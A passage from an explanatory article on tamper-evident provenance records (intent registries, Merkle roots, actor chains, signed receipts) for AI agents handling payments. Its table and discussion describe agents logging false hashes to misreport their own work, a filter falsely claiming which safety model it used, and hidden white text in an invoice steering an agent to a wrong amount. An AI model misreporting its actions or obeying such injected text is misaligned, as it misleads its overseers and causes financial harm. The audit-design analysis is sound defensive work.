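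The entries go into an external log, the *intent registry*, to which programs can add entries but from which they can't delete any. The token contains only the registry's address and a *Merkle root*, a single hash that depends on every entry. To compute it, the registry hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. With three entries, whose digests are *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub>, the third has no partner in the first round and joins in the second:

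*m* = SHA-256(*d*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *d*<sub>2</sub>)

*root* = SHA-256(*m* ‖ *d*<sub>3</sub>)

The authorization server includes the root in the token it signs, so the token stays the same size however long the log grows. This matters because Krishnan and colleagues expect chains of 20 to 50 entries or more. The registry can prove that one entry among 50 belongs to the root by supplying at most six other hashes, without revealing the remaining entries.

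Implementers first have to resolve two contradictions in the draft. The text excludes the signature from an entry's digest, but the sample code hashes the complete entry. With six entries, the sample code also pairs the hashes differently from the draft's diagram. Two programs could therefore follow the draft and compute different roots from the same log, and an investigator could mistake the difference for tampering.

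### A three-entry chain with an altered middle

Suppose the bank paid B €2,300 for an invoice of €1,450. The registry contains three entries, and the payment agent logged its order before it obtained the token for the bank. H(*x*) denotes the SHA-256 hash of *x*.

| Entry | Signer | Input hash | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | H(clerk's request) | H(directive) |
| 2 | Invoice agent | H(directive) | H(list with B at €1,450) |
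| 3 | Payment agent | H(list with B at €1,450) | H(order for €2,300) |

The entries point to the payment agent, because a list with the right amount went in and an order with the wrong amount came out. The payment agent's operator, who has gained write access to the registry, wants to blame the invoice agent. The operator replaces the output hash in entry 2 with the hash of a list that shows €2,300. The investigator then finds three faults:

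1. Entry 2 now has a different digest, which changes *m* and the root. The new root doesn't match the one in the token that the bank kept.
2. The invoice agent's signature on entry 2 fails, because the agent signed the old digest.
3. The output hash of entry 2 no longer equals the input hash of entry 3.

The operator can remove the third fault by changing the input hash in entry 3 and re-signing that entry with the payment agent's key. To remove the other two, the operator would need the invoice agent's private key and a token with the new root, which only the authorization server can sign.

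Comparing the roots works only if somebody kept the token. The registry stores no tokens, so that an intruder finds no credentials there. Krishnan and colleagues recommend that the receiver, an audit service or the authorization server archive the tokens. The authorization server obtains the root when it issues a token, so the token can't protect entries that agents add later.

### What a valid chain can hide

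The altered entry is an easy case. The table compares it with four others, in which the registry itself remains untouched.

| What happened | Signatures | Links between entries | Merkle root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits entry 2 in the registry | Entry 2 fails | Broken after entry 2 | Doesn't match |
| A proxy changes the list on its way to the payment agent | Valid | Broken after entry 2 | Matches |
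| The payment agent raises the amount and logs the true hashes | Valid | Intact | Matches |
| The payment agent sends €2,300 but logs the hash of an order for €1,450 | Valid | Intact | Matches |
| Hidden text makes the invoice agent write €1,100 for A | Valid | Intact | Matches |

The identity in the faulty entry does not always reveal the responsible agent, although Krishnan and colleagues claim that it does. In the worked example, the entry with the failed signature names the invoice agent, which did nothing wrong. A broken link is also ambiguous. When the output of entry 2 differs from the input of entry 3, a proxy may have changed the list, the invoice agent may have logged a false output, or the payment agent may have logged a false input.

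An agent can also sign a false account of its own work. A false output hash usually won't match the next agent's input hash, but no agent comes after the payment agent. The bank can instead hash the order it received and compare the result with the last entry. Other statements are harder to test. For example, an entry may name the safety model that a filter used, but the signature proves only that the filter claimed to use it. A false claim would still satisfy a policy that requires such an entry.

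Most of this detection happens after the money has been sent. For ordinary requests, Krishnan and colleagues want the receiver to verify the token's signature, confirm that the token contains a root, and perhaps check which types of entry the registry holds. They argue that having the receiver check the whole chain would add delay without improving the decision, since the agents have already produced the content and the receiver has only the token. They do, however, call for full verification of transfers in their table of risk levels.

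The bank has the order, so a full check before payment could catch the proxy and the false last entry. But the check depends on the registry. If the registry is down, the bank must either stop paying or pay without the check. Krishnan and colleagues suggest refusing high-risk operations and allowing low-risk ones with a note in the log.

Hashes also can't replace the content. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a stored list is the one the invoice agent produced, but not to reconstruct a list that the company has deleted. In the third case in the table, an investigator who had the valid hashes but not the list and the order would know that the payment agent turned one document into another, but not that the amount changed.

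### Recording who acted

The same four people designed the *actor chain*, which records agents instead of content. Prasad and colleagues updated it on 15 June and moved it from the IETF's SPICE group to its OAuth group. It offers two levels of evidence. In the *declared* profiles, the authorization server lists the agents, so investigators have to trust the server. In the *verified* profiles, each agent also signs a step proof before the server issues the next token. The proof covers the visible list of agents, the intended receiver and a hash of the chain's previous state.

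The server keeps the step proofs, and the token contains only a signed hash that links the newest proof to the earlier ones. Prasad and colleagues chose this simple chain over a Merkle tree because every step has exactly one predecessor. They admit that the evidence becomes much weaker if the server doesn't keep the proofs. The server also has to keep the agents' old public keys, or nobody can verify the proofs after a key change. They recommend a retention period of at least the longest token lifetime plus the time an audit may need.

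The receiver can sign an acknowledgment to show that it accepted a request. This would help the company if the bank later denied having received an order.

*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) puts the evidence in the token. Each time an authorization server adds an agent to the chain, it signs a receipt that names the agent and the user and contains a hash of the previous receipt. The bank can then verify the earlier steps without relying only on the server that issued the final token. McGuinness submitted version 00 in July as a standards-track proposal, whereas the April working copy had called the design experimental.

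According to the April text, a valid set of receipts proves only that trusted servers vouched for particular agents, not what those agents had permission to do at the time. A compromised server at the end of the chain can't forge earlier receipts, but it can collect genuine ones and attach them to a new token for the same agents.

The servers could also lie about an agent's involvement, because the agent signs nothing. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses this with a companion format in which each agent signs a record of its participation and the receiver it agreed to. The bank must require these proofs, because a dishonest server could otherwise leave them out.

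| Record | Signer | Where the evidence is | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent chain | Each agent or filter | External registry, with the root in the token | That an agent described its own work truthfully |
| Actor chain, verified | Each agent, and the authorization server | Server's archive, with a linked hash in the token | That the request's content was correct |
| Actor receipts | Authorization servers | Token | That the agent agreed to take part |
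| Actor-signed hop proofs | Each agent | Token | That the action was within the user's limits |

For the clerk's payments, the intent chain would probably help most, because the dispute is about an amount. The actor records become more useful when several companies' agents could have sent the same order.

### The privacy cost

To check every hash, an investigator needs the clerk's request, the invoices, the directives and the orders. Tax law already requires the company to keep its invoices for years, so they add little to the cost. Conversations between agents are a bigger concern. When agents pass on the whole conversation, as in Microsoft's framework, the last agent's input includes everything the clerk typed to the first, so a complete archive would hold that text several times.

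Storing only a hash doesn't keep short content secret, because an attacker can hash every possible value and look for a match. An amount up to €5,000, hashed on its own, has only 500,000 possible values in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. Krishnan and colleagues recommend adding a random value, called a salt, to short content before hashing it. The company then has to store the salt with the content, because nobody can check the hash without it.

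The records of who acted also reveal information. The actor chain gives all steps of a workflow the same identifier, so anyone who sees several tokens can link them. Receipts may contain fingerprints of the agents' keys, so a receiver could recognise the same agent across unrelated requests. McGuinness advises leaving the fingerprints out unless the parties that receive them have been judged safe. Prasad and colleagues let the server hide earlier agents from a receiver, though the server still sees the whole chain. Their example is a bank's wire-payment pipeline, where each system needs to know only which one called it.

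A reasonable compromise is to keep directives, orders and check results in full for as long as a payment can be disputed, and to encrypt the conversations under a separate key with a shorter retention period. The drawback is that a case like the €1,100 invoice may come to light after that shorter period ends. The invoice would still be in the archive, including its white text, but the conversation showing how the model read it would be gone.
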